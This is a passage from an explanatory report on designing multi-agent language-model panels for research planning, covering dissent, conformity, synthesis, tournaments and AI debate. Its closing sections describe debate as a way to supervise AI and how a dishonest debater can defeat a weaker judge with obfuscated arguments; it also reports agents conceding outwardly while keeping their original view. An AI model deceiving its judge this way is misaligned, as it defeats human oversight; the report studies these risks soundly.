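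In that experiment, groups designed to split into two camps chose correctly 12 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for groups designed to agree. In a 2002 study by Brodbeck and others, groups whose three members each preferred a different option were right half the time, while unanimous groups never were. But there were only three options, so every fully divided group must have included a member who preferred the right one from the start.

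For the 2006 experiment, the researchers therefore gave 135 groups of three people a choice of four job candidates, so that all three members could disagree and all be wrong. Unanimous groups hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that disagreed did significantly better even if nobody had started with the right answer, and better still if somebody had. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three differed. Disagreement helped mainly by making discussion more intense, and partly by making it less biased.

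This is the strongest evidence that real disagreement can improve a decision even when neither side is right. But the comparison didn't include a devil's advocate, and other experiments suggest that assigned dissent can also help when information is divided among group members. Roberto (2012) reports an experiment with Waddell and Yoon in which each group had a murder mystery to solve, with the clues split among its members. Groups did much better when one member had been told to question assumptions and probe the others' thinking. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that groups using an advocacy procedure discussed more information, including more of what only one member knew, than groups left to talk freely.

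In an experiment by Klocke (2007), interventions got groups to discuss more information and favour their preferred option less, but did not improve their decisions. Real disagreement did improve decisions without an intervention, even though members then more often mentioned information that suited their own preference.

### Which explanations apply to language models

People resist an assigned opponent partly because arguing back is pointless. Nemeth says that you can't change the position of someone who is playing a part, and makes a similar point in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. But someone who disagrees sincerely and persistently makes the others consider that they may be wrong.

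Among language models, this effect depends on what the designer puts in the prompt. If the software passes on an objection without mentioning that it was assigned, the other agents receive the same input as they would from an unassigned objection in the same words, so the two cannot affect them differently. A label such as "devil's advocate" could make a difference, since models learn from human writing in which people discount such arguments. A designer can check by giving the synthesiser the same objections with and without the label. If the label changes which objections end up in the plan, it is better to leave it out and let the synthesiser judge the arguments.

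Nemeth's result applies more directly to a person who reads the panel's output. A researcher who knows the Sceptic was told to object may respond by thinking of more reasons to keep the original plan. Presenting the Sceptic's objection as an independent conclusion would be misleading. But if three of ten planners chose another direction without being told to disagree, the researcher can be told that, along with the planners' reasons.

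Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey also explained their results partly by confidence. People who discover that a colleague disagrees have a reason to doubt their first choice, and so to read evidence against it. With agents, a designer can directly require a search for that evidence, as pAI/MSc does with its literature agent. Discussion intensity is also easier to control, because the software can require another round even if every agent agrees. A well-written procedure may therefore provide some of the benefits that people get only from real disagreement.

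The social consequences of dissent also differ between people and models. Nemeth argues that groups like role-played dissent because it seems to offer the stimulation of a real argument without the dislike. A model has no reputation to protect and no colleagues to offend, so it doesn't need an assigned role as an excuse to disagree. But it can also argue fluently for a plan in an assigned role and still give its original answer when the role is removed. Qian's agents suggest this is a real risk, since they argued much more when told to but almost always kept their first choice. The human findings on acceptance and satisfaction matter mainly for the people who have to carry out the plan.

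### Models that already differ

Agents can really differ because they come from different model families, have different evidence, or have been trained differently. Using different model families is the easiest to arrange. Zhang, Kim and colleagues, whose two-sided debate tests are described earlier, also compared teams of identical models with mixed teams. They added a third model, Amazon's Nova Premier, to Claude 3.5 and Pixtral, and used the same 448 science questions. They tested both the two-sided debate and a debate in which each agent had to use a different method of reasoning, such as working step by step, starting from a general principle, or writing a program.

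| Models filling the roles | Opposite sides, % correct | Different methods, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral in every role | 44.6 | 50.4 |
| Nova in every role | 52.5 | 54.5 |
| Claude in every role | 54.2 | 58.9 |
| Random mixes, average of three | 52.8 | 57.4 |
| Best of the three random mixes | 55.6 | 60.3 |
| Models matched to roles for each question | 59.2 | 66.3 |

On average, the random mixes did two to three points better than the average team of identical models, but about one and a half points worse than an all-Claude team. So mixing helps if the designer doesn't know which model is best, but may hurt otherwise. This agrees with the earlier result that a debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama did no better than GPT-4o-mini alone. The best random mix did beat Claude, but by only six questions with opposite sides, and nobody could have known in advance which mix would be best.

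Matching the models to the roles did better than any of these. For every question, each model wrote a trial answer in each role. All three models then scored every trial from 1 to 5, including their own, and the model with the highest average score in a role got that role. One model could win several roles. Compared with using Claude throughout, matching gained 22 questions when the roles took opposite sides and 33 when they used different methods.

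This doesn't show that a model's skill at a role caused the gain. The scoring criteria for the affirmative side included whether the trial reached the right answer, so the procedure partly selected good answers before the debate. With three models and three roles, it also required nine trials and nine sets of reviews before the debate began. Zhang, Kim and colleagues did not give the Claude team those 18 extra calls or test how often the highest-scoring trial was already right, so it is unclear how much the roles matter.

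The selection step did catch a fault that would spoil a planning panel. On one visual mathematics problem, the affirmative side had wrongly chosen option D. A candidate model for the negative side announced its role, then agreed that D was correct. The reviewer gave it 2 out of 5 for failing to oppose anything. Another candidate, given the same instructions, found the error, argued for E and scored 5.

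Playing a role can also make a model worse than it is alone. When Pixtral took every part in the two-sided debate about everyday scenes, it scored eight points lower than a single Pixtral, a loss too large to put down to chance. On 190 visual mathematics problems, the same arrangement gave only two fewer right answers. The loss on everyday scenes disappeared when the Pixtral agents had different methods instead of opposite sides, which left them free to agree with a right answer. They scored 70.9 per cent, slightly above the 70.3 of a single Pixtral. Different methods beat opposite sides in five of the seven comparisons between teams of identical models, and both exceptions were on the mathematics problems.

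A model that does worse alone can do better in a debate. Claude scored lower than Pixtral on the everyday scenes when each worked alone, but slightly higher when each played all the roles in the two-sided debate. The lead was only five questions, so it is weak evidence about these two models, but it is still a reason to try a model in the role before choosing it by its general test scores. These models are old, and newer ones may follow instructions to play a role more reliably.

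### Finding disagreement within one model

A designer with a single good model can still look for disagreement that nobody assigned. Language models generate text partly at random, so ten runs of the same prompt may produce two or three distinct plans. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation in a debate. Before each round, a filter agent reads all the answers, picks the ones that disagree most with each other and with the majority, and passes them on unchanged. The agents also see the last majority vote and a confidence score for each answer.

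The researchers tested this on four small models and six benchmarks. The filtered debate scored 2 to 10 percentage points higher on average than an ordinary debate with the same model, and 1 to 6 points higher than a majority vote. Adding only the confidence scores or only the last vote scored lower than the filtered debate with all four models. The results support keeping a minority answer visible, but a majority vote needs much less computation, and the test questions had known answers.

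A designer could run a single planner ten times without assigning roles, then use the two or three plans that differ most as the opposing positions. Each plan comes with reasons that the model found without being told which side to take. If all ten plans are the same, the designer needs another model, other evidence or an assigned goal to produce disagreement.

Researchers can estimate in advance how much two models differ. Suppose model X puts the theorem first in 8 of 10 unassigned plans for the neural network project, and model Y does so in 3 of 10. One plan from each will then differ on this point with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, while two plans from X will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Ten runs per model give only a rough estimate, but that is enough to notice when two models from different companies nearly always choose the same plan.

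### Which kind of dissent to use

The experiments on people support assigning dissent when the group would otherwise agree from the start, but they don't settle whether to use a devil's advocate or opposed plans. Opposed plans seem better for dividing up a research problem, because they give the synthesiser two decompositions, while a devil's advocate may leave it with one damaged plan. A devil's advocate makes more sense once there is a single leading plan. The murder-mystery experiment suggests telling the devil's advocate to question the assumptions and draw out what the others know, without requiring it to reject the conclusion.

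When unassigned runs already produce different plans, research on real dissent supports starting from those plans, even if none is clearly right. The designer can then use the goals to specify what each agent should defend and when it should concede. This combines real and assigned dissent, and it adds little work because the designer needs the unassigned runs anyway to find out whether a panel is worthwhile.

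Models of similar strength are worth mixing, particularly if they choose different plans without being told to. If one model is clearly stronger, the results on science questions favour using it in every role and giving each role different evidence, methods or goals. A weaker model is worth including only if it does something the stronger one doesn't, such as finding errors it misses.

The Pixtral and "option D" cases support testing candidate models for the Sceptic role before the panel starts. The team can take an old plan with a flaw discovered later, remove any mention of the flaw, and give the plan to each model with the Sceptic's brief. A model that approves the plan, or invents other problems and misses the real one, should not be the Sceptic. The team should also test each model on a sound plan, because a model that objects to everything would pass the first test.

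## Keeping the agents independent and running their exchange

Agents that read one another's work too early can end up writing much the same plan, even with good briefs and well-chosen models. A designer can reduce that risk by running the panel in stages. The agents write first drafts separately, read selected parts of each other's drafts, criticise them, and revise for a few rounds.

### Separate first drafts

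In the optional counsel mode of pAI/MSc, three models from different companies draft in separate copies of the project's files before they criticise one another's work. Abdelmoneum and colleagues use counsel for literature reviews, experiment designs and manuscripts, where they expect disagreement to be informative. They want to avoid cases where "one model silently committed to one line of reasoning".

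Giving each agent its own copy of the files is a sensible precaution, because agents can influence one another without exchanging messages. If one agent saves a list of important papers in a shared folder, the others may build their plans around it.

The theory and experiment tracks in pAI/MSc stay separate for longer. They share a decomposition but not their working notes, and they exchange information mainly before the system combines their results and at the start of a new cycle. Abdelmoneum and colleagues separate the tracks because one may then discover something the other missed, though they base this on their experience with the system and not on a controlled comparison.

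A planning panel can copy the arrangement. Every agent should get the same problem statement, the same budget and the same list of decisions that the people in charge have already made. In the example about training a model on its own filtered outputs, all three agents would get the limit of twelve training runs and 100 hours of checking. But the Explainer would submit its own sub-problems before receiving the Practitioner's plan for paragraph-length answers. The software should then save the first drafts unchanged, because people will need them to tell what effect the exchange had.

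Another reason to write first is that models tend to stick to what they have already said. Qian measured the probability that two open-weight models gave to their chosen option on opinion questions. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was 46 per cent when the model saw only the question and 93 per cent once the discussion included its own answer. For Inkling, it rose from 78 to 99 per cent. An agent that gives its first answer after reading a rival's plan may therefore stick to a position that is partly the rival's. The drawback of writing separately is that an agent may be hard to move from its own draft later, even when the draft is wrong.

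### Different roles, similar proposals

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* is the largest test in research planning of whether different roles are enough to give agents different ideas. It covers over 10,000 proposals on 20 topics. In a typical session, three copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic for four rounds and then wrote one proposal. The researchers ran 50 sessions per topic for each kind of group.

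They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of proposals contains. Let $K$ be the table of similarities between every pair of $n$ proposals, with 1 for identical proposals and 0 for unrelated ones, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. The score is

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

The score ranges from 1, when all the proposals are identical, to $n$, when they have nothing in common. Two proposals with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so they count as 1.38 ideas. Five doctoral students in AI also compared sets of proposals without knowing which groups had written them, and their majority view matched the score's ordering 87 per cent of the time.

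| Members of the group | Diversity | Quality out of 10 | Workability out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher, biologist and medical researcher | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |
| Three senior AI researchers with no set roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Senior, mid-career and first-year researchers | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| Leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Three first-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |

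The groups of experts, who had the most distinct expertise, produced the least varied proposals, and the groups of students, who all had the same role, produced the most varied. The experts' 924 titles used 729 different words, while the students' 632 titles used 958. On neuroscience, the experts kept combining multi-scale models, synaptic plasticity and clinical uses. The students' titles covered topics as different as memory replay in the hippocampus and alternatives to backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks.

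Giving each agent a different speciality can narrow a panel's ideas. The agents may look for a subject on which all three specialities have something to say, and if there are few such subjects, they will keep finding the same ones. The experiment probably exaggerates this effect, because the researchers used the same three experts on every topic, including reinforcement learning and optimisation. A medical researcher will tend to pull any of these topics towards medicine, which makes proposals on different topics more alike. But the experts' proposals were also less varied than the students' within a single topic, scoring 2.20 against the students' 2.76, so pooling the topics cannot be the whole explanation. The exact within-topic scores are less certain, because one comparison in the paper implies a score of 1.66 for the senior researchers with no set roles and another gives 3.09.

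A team that needs one good plan might reasonably prefer the experts, who had the highest quality scores. But they led by only 0.62 points, and the judge was DeepSeek-V3, the model that had written the proposals. The Vendi score compares the final proposals of repeated sessions, so a low score means many panels reached similar plans. It doesn't measure how much the agents within each panel disagreed along the way.

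More importantly, no agent in these groups had a goal that conflicted with another's. Their roles differed in expertise and rank, and the collaborators in the led groups had instructions to follow the leader's assignments. The study therefore gives no evidence that opposed goals fail, but it does count against expecting three job titles to have the same effect as three goals.

Rank seems to have mattered mainly when one agent directed the others. In discussions without a leader, senior researchers were slightly more varied than junior ones (3.02 versus 2.89). In the led groups, the leader opened by assigning each collaborator a direction, and later turns stayed close to that opening, with an average similarity of 0.63. The students' later turns had a similarity of 0.44 to what the first student said. A panel can avoid this anchoring if all the agents submit their drafts at the same time,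 so that none of them opens the discussion.

The researchers also report that diversity per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47 as groups grew from three agents to seven. This measure is the Vendi score divided by the number of agents, and most of the drop comes from the larger divisor. The Vendi score itself rose from 3.09 to 3.32. If it had stayed at 3.09, diversity per agent would have fallen to 0.44. A group of seven still writes only one proposal, so there is no reason to expect its proposals to be seven-thirds as varied as those from a group of three. Still, the four extra agents added very little diversity, which is one more reason to keep panels small.

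The results on separate drafting are mixed. The researchers recommend it, and their discussions started out more varied when agents wrote the first round without seeing each other's work. But with senior researchers as the agents, the final proposals scored 2.67 after a blind first round and 3.13 when they could read everything from the start, and the blind version scored lower on all 20 topics. With students, the difference was negligible. With GPT-5.1, blind drafting scored 2.53 and full visibility 2.82, both much higher than the standard discussion format's 1.66.

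One possible explanation is that three copies of a model with the same instructions write nearly the same first draft in every session. When they speak in turn, chance differences in the first message can lead the group to new ideas. If so, separate drafting preserves differences between agents but doesn't create them, so the agents need different goals or sources before they start writing.

### What each agent should read

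When the drafts are in, the designer has to decide how much of them to pass on. An earlier section recommended showing everybody each agent's full search record, so that partisan agents can't hide evidence. The agents can still draft separately as long as the records aren't shared until all the drafts are in.

Passing on every message takes a lot of computation, and repeated messages can drown out an unusual one. Nguyen and colleagues use a filter agent to pick out disagreeing replies. It returns only the replies' identification numbers, and the software forwards the original text, so the filter cannot soften an objection as an agent might when summarising a rival's. If the filter picks nothing, every agent receives all the replies.

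*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tried a different restriction. Each round, the software split the agents at random into new small groups, and agents could read only what their own group had written. Late in these discussions, critical replies remained more common than in the other formats. Splitting into groups is less practical for a panel of three, where any split leaves one agent alone, but the three can still exchange drafts in pairs before they all meet.

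The designer should also remove information about who wrote what. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models gave in to wrong answers more often when the agents who agreed on them belonged to the model's own group, and less often when they belonged to another group. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found that the same text influenced an agent differently when it was attributed to that agent instead of another. A stated record of past accuracy also swayed the three models tested more than professional status did. A real record would be worth knowing, but few agents have one for planning research. Labels such as "Plan A" and "Plan B" leave out authorship, and the software can still show which side of a trade-off each plan favors.

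### Criticism that only looks like disagreement

In Qian's debates on political and social questions, hostile instructions to stress-test each other's positions sharply reduced the agreement agents reported but hardly changed their choices. With no instruction about tone, agents reported strong agreement in 65 to 92 per cent of replies, which made these debates almost as agreeable as those in which they had to seek common ground.

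Even the hostile replies were fairly mild. When all the agents were copies of one model, hostile instructions mostly turned strong agreement into qualified agreement. Qualified disagreement was common only in mixed committees, where it appeared in about 40 per cent of hostile replies. Agents chose the label "strongly disagree" in 9 of 7,797 replies.

In another test, Qian secretly told one agent to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The agents that received these attacks expressed qualified disagreement in 76 per cent of their replies, up from 26 per cent in the natural debates. But they switched to a different option in only 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent without the secret instruction.

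Telling agents to disagree can therefore produce a convincing argument that barely affects what they would choose. A researcher reading it might conclude that the surviving plan has passed a serious test, when the agents would have kept it whatever anyone said. But on questions with no correct answer, keeping an answer is a fault only if there was a good reason to change it.

Counting options can also miss useful changes. Two agents discussed the statement that a university education matters more for boys than for girls. Both rejected it throughout, but one persuaded the other to stop arguing that university is a fundamental right. If an agent planning research drops a false assumption in the same way, the plan may lose an unnecessary experiment while its general direction stays the same. Comparing the sub-problems before and after the exchange is therefore better than comparing only the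 preferred direction.

When agents did switch options, they had usually just accepted an objection. Agents that reported strong agreement with a peer's pushback changed their option in 55 to 100 per cent of cases, though each figure comes from 20 cases or fewer. In one case, the peer had pointed out the ordinary reading of the survey question, which the agent had not considered. Qian concludes that designers should give agents different information, environments or tools instead of relying on differences in how they behave, but leaves a direct test for later.

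A critique should therefore have to contain something the other agent lacks. The instructions can require the critic to name one step in the rival plan, say how it could fail, support the claim with a source or a calculation, and state what change would answer the objection. In the example about factual errors, the critic could write, "The plan counts errors but not refusals, so a model that declines a fifth of the questions could look more accurate." This identifies the step and the remedy, while "the evaluation may be too narrow" would not be enough.

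### When agents give way to each other

Agents can also change their minds too easily, and the designer can't tell from the change alone whether another agent caused it. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the possible causes. They had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions and kept the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered these again under three conditions. In the first it only reconsidered its own answer, in the second it also saw the others' answers, and in the third it saw their reasoning as well.

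Reconsidering alone led the copies to change 37 per cent of their answers. When they saw their peers' answers without any reasons, they switched to a peer's answer in 29 per cent of the cases where reconsidering had left their own unchanged. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another, for a net gain of 54 right answers. Reconsidering alone had produced a net gain of 275, from 727 corrections and 452 new mistakes.

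Agents gave more accurate answers after seeing their peers' full reasoning than after reconsidering alone. But the majority vote was right on 77.35 per cent of all the questions either way, and sharing the reasoning used 57 per cent more tokens. Another experiment by Hao and colleagues suggests why the vote didn't improve. An agent given the answers of four peers was right 6 per cent of the time if none of them was right, 14 per cent if one was, 61 per cent if two were and 89 per cent if three were. One agent with the right answer seldom persuades the rest, and agents that join a majority that is already right raise the average accuracy without changing the vote.

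The rates vary widely between models. Reconsidering alone changed 12 per cent of answers for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. The wording of the request also matters. On a different set of questions, asking GPT-4o to answer again changed 9 per cent of its answers, while telling it to reconsider changed 17 per cent. A designer who begins each round with "reconsider your plan" may cause some of the changes that look like persuasion.

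Batra and colleagues used a similar control with three small models and found that debate increased shared mistakes. Debating agents agreed unanimously on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than agents that reflected alone. Debate did beat a majority vote over the first answers, by about one percentage point in two of the models and less in the third.

They also made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among the agents that would go on to change their answers, 49 to 65 per cent already chose the new one, compared with 13 to 35 per cent when agents reflected alone. In many cases, then, an agent changed its mind before it wrote its reasons for doing so. If an agent writes "I accept the cost estimate and withdraw my objection", that is weak evidence that the cost estimate changed its mind.

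An agent may also concede without changing its opinion. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that agents that had yielded to a majority still represented their original premise internally. Most designers can't inspect a model's internal activity, but they can keep each agent's first draft and pass it to the synthesiser along with the revised one.

These results seem to contradict Qian's, where agents rarely changed their positions, but the tests differed. Qian's agents were newer models that reasoned before they answered, and they gave opinions on questions with no correct answer. Hao and colleagues chose questions on which copies of one model had already disagreed, which probably selects for answers the model is unsure of. A research plan contains both kinds of judgement, so agents on a panel could easily be too slow to change their positions on the project's general direction and too ready to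 copy each other's sample size.

An agent should give way only when someone produces the kind of evidence its brief lists, not because the other agents prefer a different plan. Telling agents to resist one another is a poor alternative. When Hao and colleagues tried to stop agents from adopting peers' answers, whether right or wrong, they suppressed corrections as well as mistakes, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

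Opposed goals give agents some protection against joining the majority, since there is no majority when three agents defend three different plans. This protection disappears once two of them agree, so the software should pass on objections without saying how many agents support them.

### How many rounds to allow

Earlier sections described tests in which nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange, and others in which accuracy fell as the debate went on. Batra and colleagues ran twelve-round debates on 600 questions. Agents that began by disagreeing soon agreed, and their agreement became increasingly persistent. Their right and wrong answers coincided so closely that three debating agents were worth little more than one independent opinion. Agents that reflected for just as long without communicating kept more of their independence.

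These questions had fixed answers, and plans may benefit from more revision. In the experiment by Ueda and colleagues, for example, research ideas became more varied over three rounds of critique and revision. But there, a single model revised its own ideas, with no other agents to copy.

A planning panel can reasonably start with one round of separate drafts, one of critique and one of revision. Any further round should have a stated purpose. For example, the Sceptic might say that a planned comparison needs four repetitions, and the Practitioner might reply that two are enough. If the Sceptic can estimate the likely variation from existing results, a short extra round is worth running. If only a pilot experiment could settle the question, more discussion won't help, and the plan should include the pilot.

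### When to stop

Abdelmoneum and colleagues found that their system, pAI/MSc, needed separate rules for when to stop. Earlier versions kept working long after the main outputs were good enough. The team reports that this wasted money and sometimes made the outputs worse, because the agents edited too much or let the project's scope drift. A language model can always produce more text, so continued activity doesn't mean the work is still improving. The current version limits the number of repetitions, checks the outputs at each stage, and lets a person step in at certain points. When further work seems likely to add little, its instructions encourage it to stop and ask the researcher. The team doesn't consider the problem fully solved.

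A planning panel can use a simpler rule, since its output is a list of sub-problems. The software can end the exchange after the last permitted round, or earlier if a round adds no new sub-problem, source, cost or test. It should not end the exchange by default when the agents agree, because they often agree for bad reasons. It also should not require agreement before stopping, and can send any remaining disagreement to the synthesiser with each side's best evidence.

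The software also needs a rule for handling an agent that fails. In counsel mode, pAI/MSc can continue when one of the models times out or returns unusable text, as long as enough of them remain. That is acceptable when all the models have the same task. On a panel with opposed goals, losing an agent leaves no one to argue for one side of a trade-off, so the software should run that agent again before the exchange continues.

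### What to look for in the transcript

A person can catch many of these problems by reading the exchange alongside the first drafts. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* lists three signs of "polite consensus collapse" in a group with a leader: nobody objects or proposes another direction, nobody adds a sub-problem missing from the leader's opening, and the final title and abstract rearrange the opening's terms. In one neuroscience session, the leader assigned one collaborator the uses of brain imaging and the other its limitations and ethics. But the second began with "Building on Collaborator 1's point" and praised what imaging had revealed about decision-making. The final proposal was about brain imaging for disorders of memory and decision-making.

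Counting set phrases is a quick first check. Collaborators' turns opened with phrases like "Building on" or "Excellent point" in about 61 per cent of the sessions with a leader, and with ones like "I disagree" or "I'm not convinced" in fewer than 1 per cent. However, an agent with an opposed goal may write "I disagree" in every turn because its brief encourages it to, so the content of the plans is a better guide.

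| What the transcript and drafts show | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| The first drafts list the same sub-problems in the same order | The goals were not different enough, or the agents saw each other's work |
| The replies praise a plan and add detail, but question none of its steps | The agents have accepted the first framing they read |
| An agent withdraws an objection, but nobody has produced the evidence its brief asks for | The agent has given way to numbers or confidence |
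| The agents argue throughout, but their sub-problems, costs and tests stay the same | The disagreement was only a performance, or the objections contained nothing new |
| Several agents adopt one draft's wording in the same round | The agents have copied one opinion, which should count once |
| A sub-problem disappears although nobody argued against it | The agents lost it while revising |

If a change is still hard to explain, the designer can give the agent its first draft in a new session, without the other agents' messages, and ask for a revision using the same wording as before. If the agent makes the same change in most of several attempts, it would probably have made it without the panel.

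## Turning the disagreement into one research plan

When the exchange stops, the panel has several plans and some unresolved objections, but the project can follow only one plan. The designer can let the agents vote, average their figures, run a tournament, or give the decision to a synthesiser or a judge. A small experiment can sometimes settle the question instead. These methods differ mainly in how much of the panel's reasoning reaches the final plan.

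| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | How many agents prefer each option | Their reasons, and any plan that nobody proposed |
| Average | The middle of the agents' figures or scores | A single objection serious enough to sink the plan |
| Synthesiser that must answer each objection | The objections, the replies, and parts of several plans | Whatever the synthesiser misunderstands |
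| Tournament of pairwise comparisons | A ranking of many plans, with a reason for each result | Good parts of losing plans, unless another agent reuses them |
| Judge | The arguments on the point in dispute | Options that neither side defends |
| Cheap experiment | Evidence from outside the panel | Some of the budget, and questions that no experiment can answer |

### Votes, averages and objections that should stop a plan

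If three agents each vote for their own plan, the vote is tied. Voting on the parts separately can produce an incoherent plan. In the neural network project, suppose the practical agent wants only large-scale experiments and the theoretical agent wants only the theorem. The agent in charge of the narrative wants both, plus a test of whether the theorem predicts the experimental results. The theorem and the experiments get two votes each and the test gets one, so the winning plan includes the theorem and the experiments but not the test that connects them.

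Averaging works badly for judgements of a whole plan, though it works well for several estimates of one quantity, such as the hours a task will take. Suppose two agents give a plan 9 out of 10, and a third gives it 2 because a published theorem already covers its main claim. A sound but dull plan with scores of 7, 7 and 6 has the same average, 6.7, even though the team could improve that plan and can't fix the first.

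Abdelmoneum and colleagues reject voting in their counsel mode, where several models draft the same document. They argue that majority rule "would converge to the blandest common denominator", but they don't report testing this.

Their reviewer for finished papers protects a serious objection better. It checks for the five defects mentioned earlier, which also include main takeaways without supporting evidence and missing results from critical experiments. Any one of these defects caps the score at 4, regardless of the paper's strengths.

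Those conditions apply to manuscripts, so a planning panel needs its own. A plan could fail if it exceeds the budget, if an existing result covers its main claim, or if no outcome of the main experiment would count against the hypothesis. Each condition should require evidence that anyone can check, because these conditions give every agent a veto and some critics invent faults.

### Making the synthesiser answer each objection

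A synthesiser can combine parts of several plans, but it can also write a smooth summary that leaves out an inconvenient objection. Abdelmoneum and colleagues require the synthesis model in counsel mode to address disagreements explicitly and give reasons for its choices. Software can enforce a stricter version of this. It can number the objections and reject any final plan that doesn't give each number one of these replies:

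- The plan has changed, and here is the change.
- The objection is wrong, and here is the source or calculation that shows it.
- Nobody knows yet, so the plan now includes a test.
- The people in charge have to decide.

This guarantees only that a reply exists. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any choice, so the replies should point to something outside the synthesiser's own text.

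People who have to settle a disagreement also need to be able to follow it. In *PERSPECTRA*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested a system that displays a discussion among agents as threads and a map, with labels such as claim, support, rebuttal and question. Eighteen people developed short research proposals with both this system and an ordinary group chat. They revised their proposals more often and improved them more with the labelled system. That system also let them choose which agents to consult and open new threads, so the labels may not explain the difference.

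### Ranking many plans in a tournament

A tournament is useful when there are too many plans for a synthesiser to weigh at once. The best-known example is Google's Co-Scientist, a Gemini-based system that proposes scientific hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works, and Google DeepMind (2026) announced the paper's publication in *Nature* in May 2026.

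A scientist gives the system a research goal. One agent generates hypotheses, another reviews them, and a Ranking agent compares them in pairs. Every new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. Elo ratings come from chess, where a win raises a player's rating, and raises it more if the opponent was stronger. In the standard version, the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

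where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A hypothesis that is 100 points ahead should win about 64 per cent of the time.

To save computation, the Ranking agent holds multi-turn debates only between the top hypotheses and compares the others in a single turn. Another agent improves or combines the leading hypotheses, but its versions compete with the originals instead of replacing them, so a bad revision can't destroy a good idea. A "meta-review" agent adds patterns it finds across the debates to the other agents' instructions. In one illustration, 90 per cent of reviews mention that a proposed drug may not reach the brain, and this feedback ensures that every later review includes a check for the problem.

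The agents in Co-Scientist have different jobs but no opposed goals, and the Ranking agent simulates the debates itself, so the system is evidence about comparing hypotheses more than about opposition. Gottweis and colleagues compared the simulated debate with simply asking the model to pick the better idea, in matches where one idea was correct. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate was more accurate over 1,800 matches between highly rated ideas, but not over 2,000 ordinary matches. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was more accurate in both sets of matches. Debate also almost eliminated a tendency to favour whichever idea came second.

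It is less clear whether a high rating means a good research idea. On difficult science questions with known answers, higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4 per cent of the time. Across 203 research goals, ratings rose with more computation, but the system assigned these ratings itself, and the goals had no known answers to check them against. Experts ranked the output of four systems on 11 goals, with 1 as the best rank. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but random ordering would give an average of 2.5.

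The laboratory results are more impressive. Experts chose five existing drugs from the system's 30 highest-ranked candidates for a type of leukaemia, and three of them inhibited the cancer cells. They later chose three candidates from a list with no previous evidence for that use, and one inhibited the cells. The final review and selection took the experts about three hours. But they tested only drugs they had picked from the system's highly ranked candidates, so the results don't show how much the ranking contributed.

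Comparing every pair among n plans takes n(n − 1)/2 matches. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses fewer matches by running a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs each competitor with the closest-ranked opponent it hasn't yet faced. For 16 plans, four rounds of eight matches replace 120 matches. Judging each match in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the first or second plan, doubles the number of judgements from 32 to 64.

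Ratings can hide the kind of disagreement a panel is supposed to expose. Plan A may beat B on rigor, B may beat C on usefulness, and C may beat A on cost. The tournament will still rank the plans, but the right order depends on which of these qualities matters most. With only three plans, reading the reasons for the three results is easier than calculating ratings.

### Debate before a judge who knows less

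Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on problems too hard for people to check. Two models give different answers and argue, and a weaker judge decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the debaters keep dividing the disputed question into smaller ones until the judge can answer one directly.

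In one example, one debater has written a large change to a program and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single step, and then to which version of a library the program uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest. If each exchange halves the part still in dispute, ten exchanges reduce an argument of 1,000 steps to about one step to check.

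Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, in principle, a judge with little computing power can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take impossibly long. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In their much simpler experiment, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few visible pixels.

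By 2024, researchers were testing debates in which language models played both the debaters and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the results as "some positive signs" that debate made judgements more accurate on standard datasets. In one of these studies, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues also found that judges preferred longer arguments. They recommend strict word limits and judging each debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped. A planning panel can adopt both precautions with little extra work.

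*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. That helps the judge if the belief is right. But if every agent on a panel is a copy of one model, and that model wrongly prefers the worse plan, the agent assigned to the better plan may argue less persuasively.

### Arguments too long to check

Narrowing the dispute works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. In 2020, Barnes described the problem of "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into many hard ones. If one step of a 100-step argument is false and neither debater can tell which, an honest debater who picks a step at random has only a 1% chance of finding it. The judge can't reject all such arguments, because a correct 100-step argument may look the same.

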